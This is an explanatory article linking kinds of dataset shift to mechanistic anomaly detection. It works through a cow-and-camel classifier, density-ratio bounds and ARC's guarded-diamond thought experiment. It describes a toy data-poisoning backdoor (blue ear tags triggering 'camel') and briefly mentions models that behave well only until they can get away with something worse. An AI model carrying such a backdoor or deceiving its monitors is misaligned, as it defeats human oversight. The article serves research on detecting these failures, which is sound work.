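# How covariate, label, concept and semantic shift relate to changes in a model's internal mechanism

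## Kinds of shift in data, and what a model's mechanism is

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it handles afterwards. It often causes a model with good test scores to do badly in use, for example when cameras age, hospitals take in different patients, or fraudsters change their behavior. The best-known kinds are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. People who work on out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging single inputs unlike the training data, have a second vocabulary that shares some of these words.

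Both vocabularies describe data. A separate question is what computation inside the model led from a given input to its output, and whether that is the computation that usually does so. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, posed this as a research problem called mechanistic anomaly detection. The kinds of shift do not translate directly into kinds of internal change, because a model can process an unusual input with an ordinary computation, or an ordinary input with an unusual one.

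In a hypothetical example, a company trains a classifier on photographs of cows and camels. Nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand, so the classifier learns to depend on the background. Green in the lower half of the picture pushes the output towards "cow", yellow-brown pushes it towards "camel", and the animal's shape has little effect. The classifier scores well on photographs like the training ones, so nobody notices this dependence. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but does not define it. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a similar example of a loan model that links Oxford shoes to repayment and sneakers to default.

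### How a population can change

Write x for an input (a photograph) and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in testing. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

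p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

p(x, y) = p(x|y) p(y)

The joint probability of a photograph x and a label y can be written as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the two are always equal. Here p(x) is how often each photograph turns up, p(y|x) is how likely each label is for a given photograph, p(y) is the share of each class, and p(x|y) is what the photographs in each class look like. The kinds of shift differ in which of these four pieces change and which stay the same.

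Covariate shift is a change in p(x) with p(y|x) fixed. For example, the company starts to receive photographs taken at dusk, so more of its pictures are dark, but a cow in a dark picture is still labelled "cow". Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a toy example in which the input is a single number. The inputs cluster around −2 and 2 in training and around −1 and 1 in testing, and the same S-shaped curve gives the probability of class 1 in both. The test inputs are closer to the steep part of the curve, where the classes are hard to separate.

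Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed. For example, camels might go from 50% to 80% of a set of cow and camel photographs, while the pictures of each animal look the same as before. This also changes p(y|x), even though what counts as a camel has not changed. If a photograph of a distant brown shape is equally common among cow pictures and camel pictures, the probability that it shows a camel rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

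Label shift does not always change p(y|x). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that if the classes never overlap, so that every input determines its own label, a change in class shares alters p(x) but not p(y|x). Such a change is both a label shift and a covariate shift. To keep the categories separate, they add the condition that covariate shift must also change p(x|y). Without that condition, a company whose photographs are all clear would have both kinds of shift if it started receiving more photographs of camels.

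Concept shift is a change in the rule p(y|x). Suppose a company files photographs showing both a cow and a camel under "cow" until March and under "camel" from April. In the pure form, p(x) stays the same, so the company receives the same mixture of photographs, but some now have a different correct label. González and colleagues describe a similar example, in which raising the threshold for a positive result turns some former positives into negatives, although the measurements have not changed. If p(x) changes as well, all four pieces can change, and in 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues called such cases impossible to solve for the time being.

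The kind of shift also depends on what x is. Suppose the company adds photographs from dairy farms in dry country, so that cows go from 5% of the pictures taken on sand to half of them. If x is the whole photograph, this is covariate shift, because the label for any given photograph stays the same. If x is only the colour of the ground, the probability of "camel" given sand has dropped from 0.95 to 0.5, so the rule has changed. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that covariate shift persists after the inputs are reduced only if the reduced version keeps everything in the original that bears on the label (assuming the new data stay within the range of the old). Label shift persists under any reduction. If a classifier's output depends only on the ground, the shift that matters for its errors is the one in the reduced inputs.

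### Unknown classes and unfamiliar styles

Out-of-distribution detection concerns single inputs rather than populations. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017, and the field is related to the older fields of novelty detection and open-set recognition. In a typical case, the cow-and-camel classifier receives a photograph of a horse. Both of its possible outputs are wrong, so ideally the system would decline to answer. When an input's true class is not among the classes in the training set, as here, this is called semantic shift.

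A covariate-shifted input belongs to a known class but comes in an unfamiliar style, such as a pencil sketch of a camel, a blurred cow, or a cow on sand. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, counts these inputs as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats meaning and style as two independent axes, with a bicycle as an example of an unknown category and night-time driving as an example of an unfamiliar style. A sketch of a horse is unfamiliar in both category and style.

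Researchers further divide unfamiliar inputs into near and far. For the cow-and-camel classifier a horse in a meadow is near, and a scanned page of handwritten digits is far. Beyond such clear cases the line moves from one benchmark to the next:

- The first *OpenOOD* (2022) calls a dataset near if it differs from the training data only in its classes, and far if its style is obviously different too.
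- *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, grades inputs by the degree of covariate shift.
- *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a benchmark that sorts unseen classes into easy and hard by how similar in meaning they are to the training classes.
- Zhang and colleagues go by content for small image sets. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes leave no obvious "far", they look at how well existing detectors do on each dataset and group accordingly.

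The ImageNet rule is circular because it assigns inputs to the near group for being hard to detect, so the finding that near inputs are harder to detect follows from the grouping itself. "Near" is best read loosely as closely resembling the training data, and "far" as hardly resembling it at all.

### Where the words collide

The terminology was already inconsistent before out-of-distribution detection existed. "Covariate shift" was about ten years old when Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terms. They found contradictory definitions, including one that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which most authors hold fixed. They also found several names for the general phenomenon, including "changing environments", "concept drift" and "fracture points". The names are still as unsettled as they were then, but the basic split between changes in p(x) and changes in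 p(y|x) has lasted, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) builds on it.

In its older sense, "covariate shift" describes a population, but detection papers often use it to describe a single image. A single dusk photograph is not a covariate shift in the older sense, because one picture has no distribution, and the training set may have included a few like it. A population can also undergo covariate shift without containing any unusual pictures, for example if the company receives more close-ups and fewer herds. Using "covariate shift" for populations and "covariate-shifted input" for single cases avoids this confusion.

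Papers disagree on whether a detector should flag an item of a known kind with an unfamiliar surface. In what Yang and colleagues call sensory anomaly detection, the detector should flag such items, for example forged paintings or scratched parts on an assembly line. Zhang and colleagues want the same sort of item accepted, which is awkward given their own formal definition. It calls a distribution out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability falls where the reference distribution has almost none. A set of pencil sketches fits that description quite well when the training set contains no sketches.

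"Label shift" is now sometimes used for the appearance of new classes. Yang and colleagues write of "semantic (label) shift", and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates label shift with a previously absent class, while giving the usual formula with p(x|y) fixed. If the new class is horses, p(y) does change, because the share of horses rises from zero. But the training data contain no p(x|horse) that could stay fixed, so the formula doesn't apply. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives a third reading, in which p(y) changes while p(y|x) stays the same.

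Definitions of "concept shift" disagree more seriously, even about cases that ought to be easy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) define it according to the direction of causation. Where the input determines the label, as they say a customer's behaviour does in credit card fraud, concept shift is a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed. Where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, it is a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. The cow-and-camel task is of the second type, because an animal produces its photograph. By this definition, dusk photographs with an unchanged share of camels are a concept shift, but González and colleagues list a change in a camera's lighting as "global pure covariate shift". *SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021), which presents a fashion dataset, uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in either p(y|x) or p(x|y). Taken literally,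 that covers the dusk photographs and also the extra camels, since a distant brown shape is more likely to be a camel when camels are more common. From here on, concept shift means a change in p(y|x), whichever way causation runs.

Hodge and colleagues class both concept shift and new classes as semantic shift, which may lead readers to treat a changed filing rule and a new class such as "horse" as the same sort of problem. They also list a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit as a cause of covariate shift. By their own formula, this is at least partly concept shift, because a reading of 30 now goes with different weather than it did before.

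### Mechanism, trusted set, anomaly

A model's mechanism is the internal computation by which it gets from an input to an output. In the cow-and-camel classifier, early layers respond to colour, later ones add up the responses over the lower half of the picture, and the last layer compares a total for "grass" with a total for "sand". The account refers to the weights and the input only. That the company happened to photograph its cows on pasture explains where the weights came from, which is a different matter. (Writers on causality also say "mechanism" for the process that generates the data, such as a disease causing a fever; that is a mechanism in the world.)

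A trusted set is a collection of inputs on which people know, or are willing to assume, that the model behaves normally. Here it might be ten thousand daylight photographs that an employee has checked by hand. The employee confirms that the classifier's labels are right, but the classifier chose them based on the ground in the photographs. The trusted set therefore defines what is normal for this model, which can include getting the right labels for bad reasons.

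A mechanistic anomaly is an output produced by a mechanism that does not account for the model's behaviour on the trusted set. The standard artificial case is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose someone slips photographs of cows with small blue ear tags, all labelled "camel", into the training data. The trained classifier works as before on untagged animals, but it labels a tagged cow on green grass "camel".

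ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote up from joint work with Mark Xu, states the problem in general form (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the broader problem it came from). Take a function f that assigns a number to each input, here the classifier's score for "camel". On the trusted set, f varies around its average for normal reasons. When a new input's score differs from the average, the problem is to determine how much of the difference those reasons explain. Suppose the average is 0.5 and a new photograph scores 0.97. If the photograph shows a lot of sand, and the sand alone would yield 0.95, the usual mechanism explains nearly all of the difference. If it shows a tagged cow on grass, the usual mechanism predicts about 0.04, so something else must have produced the 0.97. Defining what counts as a reason is the hard part, and ARC had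 no settled answer to that.

Christiano distinguishes this from ordinary anomaly detection by noting that a model might behave anomalously on innocuous samples from its own training set, or normally on outliers. The search is for inputs that f handles unusually, whatever they look like. The blue tag is an imperfect example of anomalous behavior on an innocuous sample, because the trigger adds a new detail to the picture, though only a few pixels wide. A clearer example is a training photograph of a cow on bare concrete that the classifier labels correctly only because its weights stored a pattern peculiar to that image during training. The input is familiar, but the reason for the output applies to no other image in the set.

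More commonly, an unfamiliar input gets a wrong output through the model's usual mechanism. If a model classifies photographs by their background, it labels a cow on sand "camel" and a horse on grass "cow", and it produces each label the same way it does for any other photograph with that background. An error is therefore not the same as a mechanistic anomaly.

A grid of single cases has no separate place for label shift or concept shift. Label shift, such as an increase in camels, only adds more ordinary photographs of one kind. Under concept shift, such as the change in the filing rule, a picture with both animals in it goes through the same computation as before, and only the correct answer changes. Dusk photographs could belong in either column, depending on whether enough colour remains for the usual comparison of grass with sand.

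| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | A cow on grass in daylight comes out as "cow" because of the grass. | A cow on concrete, straight from the training set, comes out as "cow" because the weights store that one image. |
| **Unusual input** | A cow on sand comes out as "camel" because of the sand; a horse on grass comes out as "cow" because of the grass. | A camel at dusk, too dark for any colour to register, comes out as "cow" because a constant in the last layer favours that class. |

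## What each kind of shift implies for a model with fixed weights

When the cow-and-camel classifier finishes training, its weights stop changing. From then on, the same pixels always produce the same activations in every layer and the same score at the end. (For a model that adds randomness, such as a language model that samples its next word, the random draws count as part of the input.) Write M(x) for the mechanism that the model uses on input x, under whatever scheme one chooses for sorting computations into mechanisms. The share of cases in which the model uses a mechanism m is the total probability of the inputs that lead to it:

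share of m = sum of p(x) over all x with M(x) = m

The formula contains no labels, so a change in the data can make a mechanism more or less common only by changing p(x). Several results about the kinds of shift follow from this without any experiment.

### Pure concept shift changes nothing inside the model

Pure concept shift keeps p(x) fixed, so each mechanism in a model with fixed weights handles the same share of inputs as before. For example, the company's new filing rule moves photographs of a cow and a camel together from "cow" to "camel" in April. If 4% of the company's photographs show both animals in both March and April, and the classifier labels them all "cow", its error rate rises by four percentage points in April. April's photographs still activate the same units as March's did, as strongly and as often.

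No detector that uses only inputs, activations and outputs can pick this up. These data have the same distribution in both months, so such a detector raises alarms at the same rate in both. Better interpretability tools would not help, because a complete account of the classifier's internals would be the same in April as in March.

Standard statistical tests for dataset shift also miss pure concept shift, because they check only whether a batch of new, unlabelled inputs has the same distribution as the old ones. Pure concept shift leaves that distribution unchanged, so even a perfect test would detect no difference while the error rate climbed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared many such tests on datasets of small digit and object images, altered by adding noise, rotating images, removing classes and so on. The tests that did best used the outputs of a classifier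 trained on the old data.

The company could notice its own rule change by counting labels, because the "camel" folder grows by 4% of all photographs. Counting would miss a stricter kind of concept shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) uses the term "proper concept shift" only when the overall distribution of labels also stays the same. This would happen if the company moved one group of mixed photographs from "cow" to "camel" and an equally large group the other way. To detect the change, someone would have to compare individual photographs with their new labels.

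Rule changes in practice often come with new inputs. The company may have revised its rule because more mixed photographs were coming in, and a detector may then raise an alarm, but it would have done so under the old rule as well. (If a language model reads the new rule in its prompt, the rule is part of the input and p(x) changes.)

### How much more common a mechanism can become

Covariate shift and label shift do change p(x). Write q(x) for the probability of an input after the shift. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is how many times more likely the input has become. Suppose that this ratio is at most W for every input. Let A be the set of inputs on which the model uses some mechanism, and let e be the share of A before the shift. Its share afterwards is

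q(A) = sum of w(x) p(x) over A ≤ W × (sum of p(x) over A) = W × e

If W is 10, a mechanism that the model used on one input in a thousand before the shift can occur on at most one in a hundred after it. The exact rate is e times the average density ratio over the inputs in A, so a mechanism reaches the limit only if the shift makes the inputs that trigger it W times as likely. The argument holds for any way of sorting computations into mechanisms and doesn't require looking inside the model.

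Under label shift W has a simple form. The new probability of a photograph is the sum over classes of q(y) p(x|y), because p(x|y) has not changed. Dividing by p(x) and applying Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = sum over y of [q(y)/p(y)] × p(y|x)

This is an average of the ratios of new to old class frequency, weighted by how likely the photograph is to belong to each class. The average cannot exceed the largest ratio, and it equals that ratio for photographs that could only belong to the corresponding class. So W is the largest ratio. Tasche derives a matching result for labelled examples, where the density ratio of a photograph together with its label equals the ratio for its class.

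When camels go from 50% to 80% of the photographs, W is only 1.6. If they instead go from 1% to 30%, perhaps because the company signs up a desert tour operator, W is 30.

A trusted set supplies the value of e. Suppose that 10,000 photographs, drawn at random from the old population, include no case of some particular anomaly, such as a backdoor firing. If the anomaly's true rate were 0.03%, the chance that all 10,000 photographs would miss it is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. With 95% confidence, then, the rate is below 0.03%. After the shift it is below 30 times that, or 0.9%, which is up to 90 cases in the next 10,000 photographs where there would have been at most about three. The actual change depends on which photographs trigger the mechanism:

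| Photographs on which the mechanism occurs | Share before | Share after camels go from 1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Camels only (3% of them) | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| Cows and camels equally often | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Cows only | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The 0.03% holds only for the population the trusted photographs came from. If an employee checked only daylight photographs, it holds for daylight, and W has to compare the new photographs with daylight ones.

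For covariate shift, W can be hard to determine, or infinite. Suppose the input is a single number that follows a bell curve, and the shift moves the curve up by one standard deviation. The density ratio then grows exponentially with the input, so it has no maximum. One can still calculate the worst case, in which the mechanism is used only on inputs in the extreme upper tail. A mechanism with a share of 0.03% before the shift would then have a share of about 0.75% after it.

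W can be much larger for photographs, because the ratios for independent features multiply. If ten independent features each have a maximum ratio of 1.5, W is 58, and with a hundred such features it has eighteen digits. But if the classifier's computation depends only on how much green and how much yellow-brown there is in the lower half of the picture, W can be calculated from those two quantities instead of from the pixels. The result will be no larger, because the ratio for any given amounts of green and yellow-brown is an average of the ratios for all the pictures that have those amounts.

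Rabanser and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the inputs shift but a compressed representation of them keeps exactly the same distribution. They note that their tests could miss such a shift, but doubt that it happens often unless someone engineers it. If a model's later layers take only that representation as input, they would run just as they did before the shift.

### When the old data had no such inputs

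The bound requires every input that is possible after the shift to have been possible before it (absolute continuity). If horses never occurred in the old population, a photograph of a horse had zero probability before the shift, so the density ratio does not exist and the bound does not apply. Any share of the horse photographs, from none to all, may go through a mechanism that the model has never used before. The classifier that compares green with yellow-brown will probably process a horse on grass the same way as a cow on grass, but we know that from studying this classifier, not from the definition of semantic shift.

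The same is true of pencil sketches of camels, although people class them as covariate shift. The rule p(y|x) assigns the label "camel" to a sketch of a camel, but it doesn't specify what a network does with pencil lines on white paper.

If only a share s of the new inputs are of this kind, a mechanism's share after the shift is still at most W × e + s. Suppose that horses become 5% of the photographs and everything else stays in proportion. A mechanism whose share was below 0.03% now has a share below roughly 5.03%, and the horses account for almost all of that limit.

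In practice it is hard to tell inputs that never occurred in the old population from inputs that rarely did. Tasche observes that inputs can be possible in the old population but so rare that they look impossible next to their new frequency. You cannot tell from ten thousand trusted photographs whether a certain kind of picture used to occur once in a million or never. The bound is usually worthless when an adversary picks the inputs. If one old photograph in a thousand showed a cow with a blue ear tag, and an attacker now sends only such photographs, W is at least 1,000 and the bound for the backdoor is 100%.

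Even a tight bound limits only how often a mechanism occurs, not whether it does harm. A mechanism whose frequency grows to 0.9% might be the stored memory of one cow on concrete, which gives the right label. The usual mechanism can also start causing many more errors without occurring more often. If the company adds the dairy farms in dry country but the share of pictures taken on sand stays the same, the classifier compares grass with sand exactly as often as before, but its error rate on sand rises from 5% to 50%.

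Rabanser and colleagues say that shift happens constantly and is often harmless. To check whether a shift is harmful, they suggest training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then having someone label the inputs it most confidently calls new. Comparing those labels with the original model's answers gives a rough idea of the damage. The labels have to come from a person because the model's internals cannot supply the right answers.

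### Two versions of the detection problem

Mark Xu of ARC drew a related distinction in a July 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, splitting the task into an in-distribution problem and an out-of-distribution problem.

In the in-distribution problem, all samples come from one unchanging distribution, and the worry is that the model does something terrible with a tiny probability, such as one in a billion. Xu's crude policy for this case is to list every mechanism the model used on the trusted set, flag any input on which it uses another one, and let people inspect the flagged cases at leisure. If a case turns out to be harmless, they add its mechanism to the list.

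Xu argues that such a policy would rarely raise false alarms. If the trusted set has a million samples, a harmless mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million samples would almost certainly have appeared there and already be on the list. The rate of false alarms should therefore be around one in a million, and collecting more samples lowers it further.

The argument is sound for any one mechanism but less secure for all of them together. By symmetry, the chance that the next sample uses an unlisted mechanism equals the expected share of samples, among the million and one, whose mechanism occurs only once. If a network has stored many individual images and each stored image counts as its own mechanism, that share, and so the rate of false alarms, might be 5%. Xu's figure therefore depends on sorting computations in a way that yields few rare mechanisms. He seems to intend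 this, since he says that a model is not doing anything new when it uses the algorithm it learned to add two numbers larger than any it has seen.

Filan objected that strange things also happen in an unchanging world. His example was an AI journalist on the day of a coup attempt in Russia that failed within 24 hours. Flagging the journalist's response would stop it from doing its job, but a detector that lets everything unusual through would also let through a disaster. Xu replied that reporting an odd event in the usual way should count as the usual mechanism. He later allowed that "in-distribution" might be the wrong name, and said the important question is whether people can reasonably treat every novelty as an anomaly and take their time over it.

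In the out-of-distribution problem, new circumstances require the model to do new things, so flagging everything new would block useful responses along with dangerous ones. Detecting the dangerous ones therefore requires separating good new reasons from bad ones, and Xu's proposals for doing that rest on thought experiments about a guarded diamond. He thought the whole approach would most likely yield nothing, but he expected it to solve both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution problems if it worked. He thought that solving only the in-distribution problem would still catch at least some models that behave well only until they can get away with something worse, but would help little with eliciting latent knowledge.

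The density ratio helps to sort the kinds of shift into in-distribution and out-of-distribution problems. If harmless unlisted mechanisms have a combined rate of one in a million and W is 30, false alarms after the shift come to at most 30 in a million, few enough for people to inspect by hand. Label shift with moderate ratios therefore stays close to the in-distribution problem, as does covariate shift within the old range of inputs. Horses and pencil sketches belong to the out-of-distribution problem. Pure concept shift belongs to neither, since the model behaves as it did before.

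### Mechanisms in the world

Causality researchers also connect kinds of shift with mechanisms, but these mechanisms are in the world rather than in a model. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call the conditional distribution P(E|C) the mechanism that turns a cause C into an effect E. They assume that the mechanism is independent of its input, so P(E|C) contains no information about P(C), and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. One of their examples is the cell's machinery for splicing genetic messages, which may work the same way in species with different genomes.

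This assumption links the kind of shift to the direction of causation. If a model predicts an effect from its cause, a change in the inputs should leave p(y|x) unchanged, which is covariate shift. If it predicts a cause from its effect, a change in the classes should leave p(x|y) unchanged, which is label shift. Reading handwritten digits and classifying photographs of animals are both tasks of the second kind. For digits, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states that one should expect p(y|x) to stay the same under a shift only when the input is the cause.

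Schölkopf and colleagues indirectly tested the 2012 assumption that the distribution of a cause, P(C), contains no information about P(E|C), the distribution of its effect given the cause. If the assumption holds, extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model that predicts effects from causes, though they may help one that predicts causes from effects. They sorted datasets from other people's studies by direction of causation. In seven regression datasets where the target was a cause of the inputs, unlabelled data reduced the error every time (p = 0.0156, the smallest value the test can give with seven datasets). In nine where the inputs were the cause, there was usually little gain (p = 0.65). The result fits the hypothesis, but the collection is small and, as they acknowledge, the sorting was subjective.

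The old model may be unsafe to use even when the mechanism in the world, p(y|x), stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the prediction rule may still need to change, because learning from limited data favours simple functions that fit well where the old inputs were common. One such function is the ground-colour rule, which fits pasture and desert but not a dairy in dry country.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues later proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). It holds that a small change in the data usually comes from a change in a few causal mechanisms, while the rest stay the same. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf use it to infer what causes what in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022). Suppose y causes x and only the mix of animals changes. In the causal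 direction, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. In the other direction, both p(x) and p(y|x) change. The direction that needs fewer changes is probably the right one. Perry and colleagues prove that a score based on this idea finds the whole causal structure with high probability if the hypothesis holds. They also note that learning is impossible if the changes can be arbitrary.

A sparse change in the world need not be sparse inside a model. A new lens coating that tints every picture yellow is one change, but it affects the classifier's comparison of grass with sand on every photograph. New breeds, new fences and a new photographer are three changes, but they may not affect that comparison.

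The terms clash most sharply in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026), where a "mechanistic anomaly" is a single case in which a process in the world departed from its usual course. In a "measurement anomaly", the process ran normally but someone or something recorded a value wrongly. An odd pressure reading in a factory could be either, and each needs a different repair.

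Suhr and colleagues' method distinguishes a changed mechanism from a measurement error by checking the variables downstream. For example, a valve setting determines the pressure in a pipe, and the pressure determines the flow. If the pressure really is too low, the flow is low as well, and only the relation between valve and pressure is broken. If the gauge is faulty, the flow is normal, and the recorded pressure fits neither the valve setting nor the flow. Two processes going wrong together could also produce this second pattern, but by the sparse shift principle a single bad reading is likelier. For a variable with nothing downstream, the two cases look the same, and Suhr and colleagues show that the data can reveal only that one of them has happened. For other variables, they prove that one can almost always recover how often each type occurs, given a known causal graph and fairly strong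 assumptions about the form of the relations and the noise.

The method does not carry over to a neural network with fixed weights. Such a network is also a graph in which some values determine others, but those relations never break. Each unit computes the same function of its inputs for a tagged cow as for any other cow, so a trained model has no mechanistic anomalies in the sense of Suhr and colleagues, barring a hardware fault. Different inputs can still lead different units to carry the signal that decides the output. ARC therefore had to define "the usual reason" by something other than whether the parts of the network still behave as they should.

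### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the shift

People who monitor a deployed model usually have new inputs without labels, so they often cannot tell which kind of shift has occurred. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, explains that many joint distributions of inputs and labels produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

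A small example shows how far apart the candidates can be. Suppose that the only thing visible in a photograph is whether the ground is grass or sand. Before the shift, half of the animals are camels, 90% of camels stand on sand, and 90% of cows stand on grass. The classifier answers "camel" for sand and "cow" for grass, and is right 90% of the time. Afterwards, sand appears in 74% of the photographs instead of 50%. Each row of the table accounts for that figure exactly:

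| Possible explanation | Camels among all animals | Camels among sand photographs | Camels among grass photographs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 69% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Label shift | 80% | 97% | 31% | 90% |
| A mixture of both | 50% | 67% | 2% | 75% |

Looking inside the classifier does not help to choose among the rows. Its internals depend only on the photographs, so it uses its "sand" computation on 74% of the photographs in all three cases.

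The mixture in the last row is an example of factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues proposed in 2021. Under this kind of shift, the joint density ratio of an input and its label is a product, w(x, y) = u(x) v(y). Covariate shift is the special case where v is constant, and label shift is the special case where u is constant. Factorizable joint shift seemed to remove the need to choose between the two, with an algorithm that would find the right blend from unlabelled data.

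Tasche's 2022 paper shows that no algorithm can do this without further assumptions. For two classes that overlap everywhere, he proves that any proportion of camels strictly between 0% and 100% is compatible with the new inputs, and that each proportion determines exactly one pair of factors, up to a constant. Even this broad family excludes proper concept shift. If neither the distribution of inputs nor the distribution of labels changes, the only factorizable solution for two classes is no shift.

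Extra assumptions can settle the matter. The usual assumption concerns the direction of causation. Tasche recommends methods for label shift if the class produces the features, as with animals and their photographs, and methods for covariate shift if the features produce the class. This choice assumes that a particular mechanism in the world stayed fixed, which would be wrong for the dairy farms in dry country.

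Suppose an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise, and the function stays the same while either the causes or the noise change. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues sketched some rough ideas for telling which has changed, since the shape of the new distribution of effects can sometimes reveal it. For example, if the noise is Gaussian and the distribution of causes has no Gaussian component, one can remove the noise mathematically and check whether what remains has changed.

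A few labels are more useful than any of this. In the example, 10% of the grass photographs show camels under covariate shift and 31% do under label shift, so a few dozen grass photographs with reliable labels would usually be enough to tell the two shifts apart.

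## Explanations as a test of "the same reason", tried on thought experiments

Christiano and Xu at ARC used explanations to define "the usual reason". Someone works out why the model behaves as it does on the trusted set, then checks whether that explanation also covers the model's output on a new input. Nobody has a working version for a modern network, so people have mostly judged the idea by thought experiments, starting with one about a diamond in a vault.

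### The guarded diamond

Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts very accurately what they will record over the next hour if the guards follow a given plan. The owner runs many plans through the model and picks one for which the predicted video shows the diamond in its place. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others would let a robber take it while the cameras show a false picture, and the predicted video looks the same. The model may well represent the difference internally, since it has to work out what a tampered camera records, but the difference does not appear in its output. Xu told Filan that the diamond always represents a person who is happy, healthy and alive.

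ARC wants to explain, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, why the predicted video shows a diamond so often on the trusted set. Random pixels would almost never form one, let alone from several angles at once and in frame after frame. One possible explanation is that the model tracks a stable arrangement of atoms and calculates the light that reaches each camera lens.

A theft breaks this explanation even if the picture never changes. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture now stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's look, rather than because the atoms stayed in place. ARC also considers a replica correct down to the last atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement. ARC suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and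 have it still appear on camera "for the normal reason".

All of these reasons are mechanisms in the world, but the test applies to the computation inside the predictor. It therefore works only if different events in the vault correspond to different computations in the predictor.

### Which reasons can be left out

Even a carefully prepared trusted set may contain some tampering that nobody noticed, and a full explanation of the model's behaviour would then include tampering as one of the reasons. ARC's rule for dealing with this is easiest to state when the diamond can look safe for N separate reasons, never two at once, with probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted set. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but whoever prepared the set is confident that the bad ones make up at most a small fraction ε of the total. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

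sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

When the diamond looks safe on a new input, the test calculates how much of the effect each plausibly good set explains and takes the smallest amount. If any plausibly good set fails to explain the effect, the test flags the input.

Suppose there are three reasons: nobody tries to steal the diamond, the guards stop a thief, or someone tampers with the cameras. Let ε be 0.2%, so that a set of reasons has to explain at least 99.8% of cases. In one trusted set thefts are common, and the shares are 70%, 29.9% and 0.1%, in that order. In another thefts are rare, and the shares are 99.9%, 0.05% and 0.05%.

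| Reasons kept | Explained when thefts are common | Explained when thefts are rare |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 100% |
| No theft, theft stopped | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| No theft, tampering | 70.1% | 99.95% |
| No theft only | 70% | 99.9% |
| Theft stopped, tampering | 30% | 0.1% |

When thefts are common, only the top two rows reach 99.8%. Both include the stopped theft, so a successful defence passes the test. The second row doesn't include tampering, so the test flags tampering. When thefts are rare, the top four rows all reach 99.8%. One of them is "no theft" alone, which doesn't explain a successful defence, so the test flags both the defence and the tampering.

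If the reasons never overlap, the procedure reduces to a threshold, and the test flags an input whenever its reason had a share of ε or less on the trusted set. No ε can separate stopped thefts from tampering in the second trusted set, because they are equally common there. A smaller ε can help in other cases. Suppose that the guards stop 299 thieves for every one who tampers with the cameras, as in the first set, but only one trusted case in a thousand involves a thief. With ε at 0.2%, the test flags every stopped theft. With ε at 0.01%, it flags only the tampering. But someone then has to vouch that tampering occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, which is hard to know because tampering is meant to look normal.

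So whether the test flags a stopped theft depends on how many thieves came while the trusted data were being collected. The result can differ even if the weights, the input and the computation are identical and the outcome is good each time. A rise in thefts after the data are collected is a covariate shift, and it makes the test raise more alarms. If thieves come to account for 30% of cases, about 30% of cases will trigger an alarm. If the owner then collects a new trusted set, the alarms for stopped thefts end, although the model has not changed.

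ARC acknowledges that the rule can flag ordinary cases even without any shift. In its example, ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, any of which the test could mistake for tampering. ARC calls such failures mild and manageable, but its own rule would flag every input in this example. Its remedies are to use a smaller ε or to have the AI propose plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do. ARC also warns that choosing a set of reasons has to be like picking terms from a sum. If one could drop individual cases at will, some plausibly good set would always omit the case in question.

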